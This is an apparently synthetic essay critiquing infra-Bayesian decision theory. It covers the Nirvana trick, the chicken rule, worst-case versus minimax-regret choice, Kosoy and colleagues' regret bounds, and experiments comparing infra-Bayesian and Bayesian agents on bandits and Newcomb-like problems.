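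Vladimir Nesov proposed a remedy called playing chicken with the universe. The agent first looks for a proof that it will not take some action, and if it finds one, it takes that action at once. *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* applies this to Newcomb's problem. From the code of the world alone, a formal system can prove that taking one box yields $1,000,000 and that taking both yields $1,000. Suppose it could also prove that taking one box yields $42. The two results for one box conflict, so the system could prove that the agent does not take one box. The agent would then take one box, and the system would have proved something false. A sound system proves only truths, so it cannot prove the $42 result. The agent therefore uses the correct values and takes one box.

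This agent threatens to take any action it proves it won't take. The threat does no harm, because the agent never has to carry it out. In effect, the agent judges an action by what happens in every model of arithmetic in which it takes that action, and its threat ensures that each action has at least one such model. For actions the agent does not really take, these models are a mathematical version of impossible worlds. They can contain a "proof" that the agent will not take the action, though no real proof exists, and this "proof" makes the agent take it there.

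An infra-Bayesian agent has the same rule built in, because an action without a next state gets the highest value. For the same reason, it can't fall for the false proof about the $10. But it lacks soundness. A standard system of arithmetic presumably proves only truths, whereas many of the hypotheses in a prior are false guesses, so an infra-Bayesian agent may have to carry out the threat.

How much this matters depends on the number of rounds and on whether the harm is permanent. Suppose pulling a harmful lever yields 0 in that round, and leaving it alone yields 0.6. Under one hypothesis, with weight w, the agent can't pull the lever. The other hypothesis, with weight 1 − w, describes the lever correctly. A contradiction counts as 1 for the whole series of rounds. The table gives the value of w above which the agent does better, by its own scoring, to pull the lever once and then leave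 it alone.

| Rounds | Harm lasts one round | Harm is permanent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| 10 | 0.130 | 0.600 |
| 100 | 0.015 | 0.600 |
| 1,000 | 0.0015 | 0.600 |

If the harm is temporary, a long-lived agent tests even an unlikely claim that it can't pull the lever, because the test eliminates the false hypothesis and the loss of 0.6 is small over a thousand rounds. If the harm is permanent, the agent tries only when it is more than 60% confident that it can't pull the lever. This is unsettling, since an agent that is 70% confident destroys itself. With infinite utility for contradictions, any positive weight on the claim would be enough to make the agent try.

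Kosoy and Appel's condition that Murphy always have an option free of Nirvana rules out such hypotheses, and Gelb's models of predictors satisfy this condition. The objection therefore does not affect the solutions to Newcomb's problem and counterfactual mugging. It still applies to the broader idea that an agent can safely treat anything it believes impossible as an empty set. In outlining infra-Bayesian logic, Kosoy suggests a prior that favors hypotheses with short descriptions, and "this action leads nowhere" is very short. Someone building an agent with such a prior would have to exclude hypotheses like this one or make sure that the agent could survive testing them.

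### Evidential theory with some worlds removed

A reader of one introduction to the theory thought the Nirvana trick amounted to evidential decision theory. An evidential agent that gives zero credence to worlds where Omega is wrong also expects a full box if it takes one and an empty box if it takes both. The reply was that the two theories do agree on Newcomb's problem but differ on counterfactual mugging, where the infra-Bayesian agent pays after the coin lands heads and the evidential agent does not.

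That is a sound defense of the theory as a whole, but it does little to justify the empty set. The two agents differ over counterfactual mugging because they update differently, and the Nirvana trick combined with separate conditioning gives the evidential answer. If the evidential agent instead chooses a complete policy in advance and sticks to it, it pays in counterfactual mugging and refuses in XOR blackmail, because those policies do better on average. It then gets all three problems right without any empty sets.

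The evidential agent still needs a credence for each policy it might follow, and if it is certain that it won't follow one, conditioning on that policy means dividing by zero. Some people who work on proof-based agents therefore recommend the chicken rule to evidential theorists, because it stops the agent from becoming certain. An infra-Bayesian agent puts no probabilities on Omega's prediction, so it can assess a policy without first estimating how likely it is to follow it.

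The other difference is that the empty set excludes fewer wrong predictions. Zero credence in wrong predictions excludes all of them, including those that nobody would ever discover, while the empty set excludes only predictions that the agent's behavior contradicts. With a full-box predictor and transparent boxes, the evidential agent that chooses in advance gives no credence to an Omega that misjudges what it would do with a full box, so it chooses a policy that earns the million. The infra-Bayesian model lets Murphy make this misjudgment, because the agent never sees a full box and so never contradicts the prediction. Under the model, nobody will catch Omega being wrong. This is a weaker claim than "Omega cannot be wrong", so the reader's description is inaccurate.

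### Statistics and structure

After the podcast, one commenter argued that infra-Bayesianism deals with the statistics of an environment and not with its internals. The commenter took the failure with transparent boxes as a sign that the theory selects actions that do well across a set of distributions, when the choice should be based on what logically causes a program to succeed. On this view, further progress would need an account of logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about facts that follow from what one already knows.

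Kosoy disagreed, arguing that the structure of a hypothesis reflects the structure of the problem. She expects the amount of experience an agent needs to depend on the problem's actual complexity, whereas an agent that treated the world as a black box would have to find a good policy by trial and error. Suppose that Omega asks ten yes-or-no questions and, for each question, pays a fixed, unknown amount if it predicts that the agent will answer yes. A black-box learner might have to try a large share of the 1,024 possible combinations of answers, but an agent whose hypothesis includes Omega's rule only has to learn the ten amounts.

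Her point holds for learning, but a hypothesis can have a useful structure without representing why a prediction is correct. Gelb observes that her model of Newcomb's problem is equivalent to an ordinary environment. That environment would be just as accurate if Omega filled the box after the choice. Once Murphy has chosen, the model doesn't distinguish a predictor that simulates the agent from an assistant who waits to see what the agent does. Another critic complained for a similar reason that the trick returns only what the modeler puts in, and said it might have added to our understanding if the infinite utility had arisen organically. The infinite utility does arise organically from the empty set, but the modeler still has to say what is impossible, and the best policy follows from that.

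I doubt that this is a serious loss for the opaque box. If two worlds give the same results under every policy, the agent can't tell them apart from experience and has no use for the difference. The loss is harder to dismiss for transparent boxes, because there the connection between the policy and the box affects what the agent earns. Kosoy conceded that the objection has some truth here. She said that an agent's beliefs must take a form that it can learn, and that a "god-given system of logical relationships" does not.

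Kosoy has also proposed a way to bring logical facts into the theory. In a variant of counterfactual mugging, Omega replaces the coin with a calculation whose result only looks random, such as whether some distant digit of pi is even. If the digit is even, it could not have been odd, so the branch in which Omega would have paid was never possible. Kosoy told AXRP about an extension called Turing infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning, in which the agent has access to a computer that can run any program and treats it as part of the environment. The result of a calculation is then another observation, and before making it the agent can be uncertain about the digit in the same way as about a coin. She considers this approach fairly elegant. If it works, it does so because of the computer and the update rule, and the empty set plays no part in explaining how a false mathematical statement could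 have been true.

### One symbol for several kinds of impossibility

On AXRP, Kosoy described the empty transition kernel as representing an impossible event, then as a contradiction, and then as something that "this hypothesis, forbids from ever happening". In everyday use these are different things. It is logically impossible for a program to output both 0 and 1 on the same run, and physically impossible for a signal to outrun light. A door's opening may be impossible only in the opinion of someone who thinks it is locked. In the theory, all three can be the same ⊥, with the same value of 1.

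The distinction matters once the agent acts. The agent will never be in a position to regret having counted on a logically impossible outcome, but it can still try to bring about a physically impossible one, and something will happen when it does. For example, the signal arrives late. A hypothesis that assigned ⊥ to the attempt would be false, and a better one would include the late signal as an ordinary next state. An attempt to open a locked door may even succeed. In this framework, actions are outputs that the agent can always produce, so a modeler who wants true hypotheses should never assign ⊥ to an action just because it is bound to fail.

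One reply is that no objective or privileged line separates the possible from the impossible. Soto argues this in *On the use of impossible worlds*, along with the claim that counterfactuals are fundamentally about what we believe. He connects his view with W. V. Quine's picture of knowledge as a web, in which we give up some beliefs much more readily than others. A theory that makes impossibility relative to a hypothesis fits this picture rather well. An infra-Bayesian agent's prior could reflect the difference between arithmetic and a hunch that a door won't open if every hypothesis ruled out violations of arithmetic and only a few ruled out the door opening.

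I find this reply persuasive about possibility in general, but the theory uses the resulting degrees in an odd way. Confidence that something can't happen ought to make an agent disregard it, but in this theory it does so only when Murphy is choosing. When the agent is choosing, the more weight it gives to hypotheses that forbid an action, the more it values that action, as with the lever.

If something happens that every hypothesis forbade, all the weights fall to zero and the agent has nothing left to rescale. Adding a hypothesis that allows anything does not help if some history that the observation has ruled out had a utility of 0. Under that hypothesis, Murphy could have put all the probability on that history, so the worst case is 0 whatever the agent does next. This problem can arise only from a mistaken belief, since a real contradiction can never happen. But the theory represents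 both by the same empty set, so the agent cannot tell beforehand which of its impossibilities might happen.

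## Whether worst-case choice is justified

Critics usually complain that maximin is too pessimistic. One reader of the early posts gave the example of an agent with Knightian uncertainty about whether a meteor is about to strike. A few things, such as saying goodbye to friends, would keep a little value even if it did.

| Policy | No meteor | Meteor | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work as usual | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
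| Say goodbye | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

The maximin choice is to say goodbye, however far-fetched the meteor is. If the meteor made goodbyes worthless too, both policies would have a worst case of 0, so maximin would rank them equally.

### A prior over disasters

The standard defense is to make the meteor a separate hypothesis with a prior weight w, since the agent averages over hypotheses and takes minima only within them. Let g(π) be what policy π guarantees if there is no meteor, and let c be what every policy guarantees if there is one. Then:

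score(π) − score(π′) = [(1 − w) × g(π) + w × c] − [(1 − w) × g(π′) + w × c] = (1 − w) × [g(π) − g(π′)]

In the earlier example, the meteor's contribution cancelled because the meteor destroyed everything whatever the agent did. With the numbers in the table, it almost cancels. Goodbyes are worth 0.02 more than work if the meteor strikes and 0.6 less if it doesn't, so the agent says goodbye only when w exceeds about 0.97. A reply to the reader made the same point, that the farewells matter very little compared with what is at stake under the other hypotheses.

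Weighting the meteor by its probability works only if the meteor is in a hypothesis of its own. If a modeler puts the meteor and the ordinary day into one set, no weight applies to either, and the agent goes back to saying goodbye. The theory has no rule for deciding which kinds of ignorance deserve a probability and which belong inside a set.

The defense also assumes that the disaster leaves the agent little to decide. Suppose instead that the agent controls a stock of resources. Under one hypothesis, the resources do ordinary good. Under another, anything may happen to any resources the agent leaves intact, including uses much worse than having no resources. The agent can limit how bad the worst outcome is by destroying the stock.

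| Policy | Ordinary use | Anything may happen, worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the resources | 0.51 | 0.00 |
| Burn them | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Keeping the resources scores 0.51 × (1 − w) and burning them scores 0.50, so the agent burns them once w exceeds about 0.02. The frightening hypothesis does not cancel out of this comparison, because it is the one under which the agent's choice matters most.

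The hypothesis is only that anything may happen, so a Bayesian would spread its 2% probability over good and bad uses of the resources. If those uses averaged 0.50, it would keep the resources for any w below 1. The infra-Bayesian agent puts the whole 2% on the worst use and burns the resources. A Bayesian might burn them too if it gave that use a probability of 2%. A prior therefore limits the weight the agent gives to a pessimistic hypothesis, but it doesn't stop the agent from assuming the worst within that hypothesis. Experience can't correct the mistake either, because the agent can't recover the resources after burning them.

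### Judging policies by regret

Minimax regret is the best-known alternative that also uses no probabilities. For each environment in the set, one calculates how far a policy falls short of the best policy for that environment. One then chooses the policy whose largest shortfall is smallest.

Minimax regret handles the meteor problem without a prior. Working as usual falls short of the best action by at most 0.02, while saying goodbye can fall short by as much as 0.60, so the agent works. In the urn problem, where the chance of red is between 0.2 and 0.6 and declining yields 0.45, minimax regret is less cautious than maximin.

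| Policy | Shortfall if red is 0.2 | Shortfall if red is 0.6 | Largest shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on red | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.60 |
| Bet on black | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Decline | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.35 |

An agent that minimizes its maximum regret bets on black, whereas a maximin agent declines. Minimax regret helps less with the resources. Keeping them can turn out worse than burning them by 0.50. Burning them can turn out worse than keeping them by the value of their best possible use minus 0.50. If that use is worth less than 1, the agent burns the resources, and without a prior it does so however unlikely the danger is. If it is worth 1, the two policies tie.

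The rule has its own defect, because an option the agent rejects can change its choice among the others. Suppose the agent may also buy a ticket for 0.3 that pays 2 if the ball is red. Net of its price, the ticket is worth 0.1 if the chance of red is 0.2 and 0.9 if it is 0.6. The largest shortfall is now 0.60 for betting on red, 0.50 for betting on black, 0.45 for declining and 0.70 for the ticket. The agent doesn't buy the ticket, but the offer makes it decline instead of betting on black. A maximin agent declines with or without the ticket, because it scores each policy independently of the others.

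Halpern and Leung's version of minimax regret multiplies each shortfall by a weight attached to the distribution. Suppose the distribution with red at 0.6 has weight 1 and the one with red at 0.2 has weight 0.3. Without the ticket, the largest weighted shortfalls are 0.18 for red, 0.20 for black and 0.15 for declining, so the agent declines. If the second weight falls to 0.1, the largest weighted shortfall for red drops to 0.06 and the agent bets on red. With these weights, evidence against a distribution can gradually reduce its influence, which plain minimax regret does not allow.

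Kosoy's objection to this approach concerns learning. In the bit sequence used to introduce the theory, every even-numbered bit is 0 and the odd-numbered bits may be anything. An agent guesses each bit and earns 1 for each correct guess. Someone who knew the true sequence would get every bit right, but a deterministic agent that has learned everything there is to learn may still miss all the odd-numbered bits, so its average shortfall per guess can stay at one half forever. No agent can learn in this world if learning means that the shortfall goes to zero.

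Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, cite a more severe result of this kind. In some robust decision processes, regret against the best action in hindsight has a lower bound that grows exponentially with the length of an episode. They therefore measure regret against the guarantee that the true hypothesis offers. In the example with the bits, that guarantee is one half, and an agent that guesses 0 on every even bit has no regret.

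*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) describes the change as accepting a weaker notion of regret in exchange for assuming less about the environment. The change surprised Vinayak Pathak, who had expected credal sets to be a new way of describing uncertainty over environments, with regret still defined separately for each one.

Her argument is a good reason not to promise a learner more than the guaranteed value, but it has less bearing on single decisions. An agent that faces the urn once has nothing to learn. Hindsight regret is too demanding a standard over a million rounds, but that does not make declining wiser than betting on black.

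### What the learner gets in return

For an agent that does learn, the theory's promise is that if the true environment lies in a hypothesis from a learnable class, the agent's average utility will in the long run be at least what that hypothesis guarantees. Let V be the guarantee per round to someone who knew the hypothesis, and let R(T) be the learner's regret over T rounds. By the definition of regret:

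average utility per round ≥ V − R(T)/T

Learning means that R(T)/T goes to zero. When several hypotheses are true at once, the inequality holds for each. As Appel and Kosoy point out, a learner with low regret on every hypothesis therefore does at least about as well as the most favorable true hypothesis guarantees, so it can take advantage of an environment that isn't hostile.

How useful this is depends on what the hypotheses leave unspecified. Suppose an agent guesses the flips of a coin whose chance of heads is between 0.2 and 0.6.

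If the coin's bias never changes, the agent can have a separate hypothesis for each possible bias and learn roughly which one is true. With a bias of 0.6 towards heads, it ends up guessing heads and is right 60% of the time.

If something picks a new bias from the range before every flip, past flips don't help the agent predict the next one, as with the urn whose chance of red could change at each draw. The natural hypothesis allows any bias in the range at each flip, so guessing tails guarantees only 0.4 and guessing heads only 0.2, however many flips the agent has seen.

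Now suppose that the coin really has a fixed bias of 0.6 and the agent has only the hypothesis that allows the whole range at every flip. It guesses tails forever and is right 40% of the time, when guessing heads would have made it right 60% of the time. By the theory's measure it has no regret, because 0.4 is the most it could guarantee under its hypothesis. An agent that has both kinds of hypothesis learns that the more precise one is true and does better. The best answer to the charge of pessimism is therefore that a learner need not remain pessimistic about anything for which it has a more precise true hypothesis, though whether it has one depends on who chose its hypotheses.

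### How strong the guarantee is

David Matolcsi studied the theory during a three-and-a-half-month fellowship under Kosoy and ended up mostly critical of it. His *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* (2023) starts with a failure that the theory does prevent.

Suppose one action has utility 1 and another has utility 0, whatever the agent observes. The agent's hypotheses all say that each observation is random and depends only on the latest action. Consider a policy that plays the bad action as long as the observations alternate between 0 and 1, then switches permanently to the good action once they stop alternating. Random observations soon break the pattern. If the observations are fair coin flips, the policy plays the bad action only twice on average, so it has very low regret under the agent's hypotheses. But if the real observations alternate, the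 policy plays the bad action forever.

A classical learner can have this defect and still meet its own standard, because none of its hypotheses makes the alternating sequence likely. An infra-Bayesian learner with the defect fails its own standard if one of its hypotheses is that the observations may be anything. Under that hypothesis, an agent that always plays the good action is guaranteed 1 per round, but Murphy could choose the alternating sequence and leave the defective policy with 0. The policy therefore has large regret and doesn't count as having learned the hypothesis.

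*A very non-technical introduction to infra-Bayesianism*, Matolcsi's shorter account of the same argument, shows a limit of the guarantee. The agent has to guess a sequence of bits, one for each whole number. A bit is 1 if its number is divisible by a square larger than 1, and 0 otherwise. Every fourth bit and every ninth bit is therefore 1, since 4 and 9 are squares. No finite machine produces the full sequence, but the agent has hypotheses that fix some of the bits in a regular pattern and leave the rest to Murphy.

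"Every fourth bit is 1" is one such hypothesis, and it is true. Murphy can foresee the agent's guesses and make them wrong on every bit the hypothesis leaves open, so the agent is guaranteed to guess only a quarter of the bits correctly. Adding the rule for every ninth bit raises this to a third. Adding rules for more squares raises it further, toward 39%, the share of whole numbers divisible by a square greater than 1.

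Matolcsi shows that a successful learner need not get the fourth bits right. A policy can learn well in general but guess 0 every time for as long as the observations match this exact sequence. On the sequence it misses every fourth bit but is still right about 61% of the time, which is more than any true hypothesis of this kind guarantees. Murphy therefore gains nothing by producing the sequence, so a learner can have low regret under all its hypotheses without ever finding the better policy of guessing 1 on the fourth bits and 0 elsewhere, which would be right about 86% of the time.

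Matolcsi was only moderately satisfied with the result, though he thought it better than what classical theory offers. He says Kosoy doesn't consider the fourth bits a more natural goal than the total, since what matters is how well the agent does overall. A reply under the post added that a wrong guess on one bit might make other bits easier to guess. Both points are fair defenses of scoring by total utility, but the gap between 61% and 86% is also a gap in total utility, and the guarantee doesn't rule it out.

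Matolcsi also stresses that no theorem applies to a class of hypotheses that cannot be learned. For example, one hypothesis might say that going left on the first move sends the agent to heaven forever and going right sends it to hell, while another reverses the two. Whatever the agent does, it has enormous regret under one of them. Learning theorists call such an irrevocable mistake a trap. A class is usually learnable if a short period of error never does much long-run harm, as when the agent can always return to any state it has left. Matolcsi observes that neither classical nor infra-Bayesian theory has a good account of what to do when there may be traps, and that the real world is full of them, most obviously death. The burned resources are another example. The long-run guarantee for worst-case reasoning therefore does not apply when mistakes are permanent, which is when such reasoning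 seems most attractive.

### Whether the results justify the effort

Matolcsi concluded that the general guarantees anyone could prove for infra-Bayesian learners were "pretty weak", though he allowed that the theory might be a step toward stronger ones. He had expected so much mathematics to produce more results, but he thought the output was impressive for essentially two people's work over a few years. He also doubted that real AI systems would resemble any idealized agent closely enough for theorems about such agents to be useful. He compared relying on those theorems to using a better theory of optimization to help raise the young Napoleon to be peaceful.

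Matolcsi raised a different objection in *Infra-Bayesianism naturally leads to the monotonicity principle*. Agents that follow infra-Bayesian physicalism, the later version of the theory, can only act as if no event had negative value, so they couldn't regard the creation of a suffering person as bad in itself. Matolcsi argues that the same restriction follows from infra-Bayesianism more generally, given some reasonable extra assumptions, and considers it a significant flaw. How much it counts against the theory depends on those assumptions, which the decision rule alone does not require.

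Kosoy defended the theory's results on Newcombian problems against the critic who said that the Nirvana trick returns only what the modeler puts in. She said that in repeated games a classical reinforcement learner can fail to reach the best long-run utility, but an agent that meets the infra-Bayesian standard reaches it if the problem is pseudocausal. She granted that this standard describes what an algorithm should achieve and is not itself an algorithm.

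A longer exchange under the shorter post concerned what counts as a result. Matolcsi distinguished internal results, which interest people who already use a theory, from external ones, which answer questions that others had already asked. Complex analysis, for example, is valued partly because it helped prove facts about prime numbers. He accepted the work on Newcomb's problem as external, but not the theorems about bandits. A defender of the theory replied that the original question was how to describe intelligent agents mathematically, and that infra-Bayesianism is supposed to be part of the answer rather than a tool borrowed to find it. On this view, a theorem about a toy problem is a step toward regret bounds so strong that any algorithm satisfying them would plausibly be a general intelligence. Nobody has come near such a bound, but there has been progress on toy problems since the exchange.

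### Regret bounds from 2024 to 2026

In a bandit problem, an agent repeatedly picks one of several options, called arms, and only its knowledge carries over between rounds. In Kosoy's 2024 master's thesis at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, each arm has a fixed but unknown credal set of outcome distributions. On each round, an adversary picks one distribution from the chosen arm's set.

In one of her examples, a town has one road from a residential area to the beach, another from the same area to the cinema, and a third that crosses both. A controller sets how long each traffic light stays red or green to keep waiting times low. The average number of leisure trips is constant but unknown. How people divide those trips between the beach and the cinema can change with the weather, the films or the lights.

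Standard bandit theory doesn't model this well. Its stochastic version requires each setting of the lights to have a stable average result. Its adversarial version drops this requirement, but with infinitely many settings it needs each day's reward to vary regularly with the setting. That may fail here, because drivers may switch roads abruptly when a light gets too slow. Kosoy requires only that the set of possible responses vary regularly with the setting. Her algorithm's regret over N rounds then grows roughly as √N, so the average regret per round goes to zero. If the best setting is better than the others by a clear margin, regret can grow as slowly as the logarithm of N.

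The 2025 paper by Appel and Kosoy moves from this family of problems to a general theory. Their algorithm keeps an estimate of what each action leads to and draws its next action from a lottery. It designs the lottery so that, for any model, the lottery either does well under that model or gives results that help distinguish the model from the estimate. This comparison is one-sided, because a broad credal set allows every outcome that a narrower set inside it allows, so data that fit the narrower set cannot refute the broader one.

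Their upper and lower bounds don't meet, but they suffice to identify the classes of models for which regret can grow as the number of rounds raised to some power less than 1. For the linear problems that Kosoy had studied, they reduce the dependence on the dimension of the class from quadratic to linear. The theory assumes that the agent knows how its reward depends on actions and observations, and that nature stays within the true model on every round. It does not address how long the calculations take.

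Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, describe a learner whose running time is polynomial in the size of the problem and the number of rounds T, and whose regret is about √T, ignoring logarithmic factors. No learner could improve on √T by more than logarithmic factors, because ordinary linear bandits are a special case with that lower bound.

A hypothesis in their setting is a set of linear equations connecting the chosen arm with the average outcome. The learner doesn't know the equations, so it keeps a record, in the form of an ellipsoid, of the combinations of arm and average outcome that it has evidence for. A simple version of the algorithm plays in blocks of n rounds:

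1. For each arm, find the lowest reward among the average outcomes that the ellipsoid allows.
2. Play the arm for which this figure is highest, for the whole block. (If the ellipsoid allows no outcome at all for some arm, play that arm to find out about it.)
3. If the block's average outcome falls outside the ellipsoid, enlarge the ellipsoid to include it.

The ellipsoid leaves out bad outcomes that the adversary hasn't used yet, so the figures in the first step are, if anything, too high. When one of them is much too high, the learner loses at most a block's worth of reward and enlarges its record, which can happen only about log n times. In every other block, it loses about √n to noise in the averages. There are T/n blocks, so the total loss is about n × log n + T/√n, or roughly T^(2/3) when n is T^(2/3). The final version ends a block as soon as the evidence against its estimate is strong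 enough, which reduces regret to about √T. Kosoy and Pathak report that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra found this improvement, working from their notes.

The charge of pessimism applies only partly to this algorithm. Like many successful bandit algorithms, it is optimistic about what it can still learn, and tries the arm that would be best if its favorable estimates were correct. It is pessimistic only about what the adversary may do within the hypothesis. An agent that was pessimistic about which hypothesis is true would avoid unfamiliar arms and never learn about them.

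The assumptions are narrow. The arms and the outcomes must each fill a ball, rewards must be linear, and the set of solutions to the equations must not be tangent or nearly tangent to the ball of outcomes. Small changes to these assumptions make the problem NP-hard, meaning that an efficient algorithm for it would also solve a large family of problems for which no efficient algorithm is known. The problem becomes hard if the outcomes fill a simplex (the shape formed by all probability distributions over a finite list), if the arms fill a general polytope, or if the equations are slightly more complicated.

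In these cases, even an agent that knows the true hypothesis can't efficiently find its best arm. Kosoy and Pathak also give an example where finding the best arm is easy but learning the hypothesis is still hard. With a finite list of arms, a standard algorithm for adversarial bandits removes the difficulty.

### The first program

Aryal and colleagues built their program for bandits and Newcomb-like problems with a small number of hypotheses. When given a single a-measure, it exactly matched a Bayesian agent. Three further experiments tested it in cases where infra-Bayesian and Bayesian decision theory can differ.

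In one example, an agent chooses between two arms whose chances of a reward change at every step. The first arm's chance is always between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second's is between 0.4 and 0.8. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulls the second arm, because its chance of a reward is at least 0.4, while the first arm's can be as low as 0.3. At worst, the agent's expected reward is 0.3 per step less than the first arm would give, when the chances are 0.7 and 0.4. A Bayesian agent whose prior favors the first arm can fall short by 0.5 per step, when the chances are 0.3 and 0.8.

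The comparison is a weak test of worst-case choice because Aryal and colleagues gave their Bayesian agents priors that put all the probability on one corner of the range. They acknowledge that a uniform prior would also recommend the second arm. Minimax regret recommends it too, since its largest shortfall is 0.3, compared with 0.5 for the first arm. Aryal and colleagues do not present the experiment as a case of learning. The infra-Bayesian agent stays with the second arm even if the first does better for thousands of steps, just as it stayed with its choice when the coin's bias was reset at every flip.

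In the trap bandit, the agent doesn't know which of two arms gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and which does so with probability 0.3. In a safe world, these are the only rewards. In a risky world, the 0.7 arm also sometimes causes a loss of 1,000. The Bayesian and infra-Bayesian agents both assign ordinary probabilities to which arm is which. The Bayesian agents also have a prior probability that the world is risky, while the infra-Bayesian agent has Knightian uncertainty about it. "Greedy" agents always take the action that looks best at the moment. Regret here is the shortfall from the best policy for the true world.

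| True share of risky worlds | Agent | Prior probability of risk | Median regret | Catastrophe rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 9.6 | 0.040 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 0.99 | 9.6 | 0.040 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 0.01 | 609.6 | 0.650 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 39.6 | 0.000 |
| 1% | Greedy Bayesian | 0.01 | 0.4 | 0.015 |

When most worlds are risky, the infra-Bayesian agent does far better than a Bayesian with a badly wrong prior and exactly as well as one with the right prior. When most worlds are safe, its median regret is about a hundred times that of a Bayesian with the right prior. Thompson sampling, a different way of exploring, reduces the regret of the Bayesian with the badly wrong prior only slightly, to 595.2.

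The figures fit runs of 100 pulls in which the trapped arm has a 1% chance of catastrophe per pull. Each pull of that arm then adds 9.6 to the regret on average, so a regret of 9.6 corresponds to one pull and 609.6 to 63 or 64. In a safe world, each pull of the worse arm adds 0.4, so a regret of 39.6 means that the infra-Bayesian agent chose the worse arm 99 times out of 100. It never learned that the world was safe because it avoided the arm that could have shown this.

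On the same figures, a Bayesian that has learned which arm gives more reward gains 0.4 by choosing it in a safe world and loses 9.6 in a risky one. It should avoid the arm whenever it puts the chance of a risky world above 4%. A Bayesian with an even prior would therefore have been about as cautious as the infra-Bayesian agent, with similar results in both kinds of world. Aryal and colleagues tested only the priors 0.99 and 0.01. Their experiment shows that worst-case choice protects an agent from a prior that is much too confident of safety, but gives up substantial reward when the world is safe. It doesn't show an advantage over a moderately cautious Bayesian.

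The remaining experiment is a version of Newcomb's problem with $1 in the transparent box and either $10 or nothing in the opaque one. The agent may use a private coin to take one box with probability p. A predictor with accuracy α, between 0.5 and 1, foresees one-boxing with probability p × (2α − 1) + (1 − α). The agent's expected winnings are therefore:

10 × [p × (2α − 1) + (1 − α)] + (1 − p)

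If p is the probability of taking one box and α is the predictor's accuracy, the expected payoff changes by 10 × (2α − 1) − 1 per unit increase in p. This rate is positive when α is above 0.55. The program correctly took one box above this accuracy and both boxes below it.

The agent knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy from the start, and the program did not update its beliefs between rounds, so the experiment did not test learning. It did not test the empty set either, because wrong predictions pay $0 or $11 and no combination of prediction and action leads to ⊥. Any agent that chose p to maximize the formula would have done the same.
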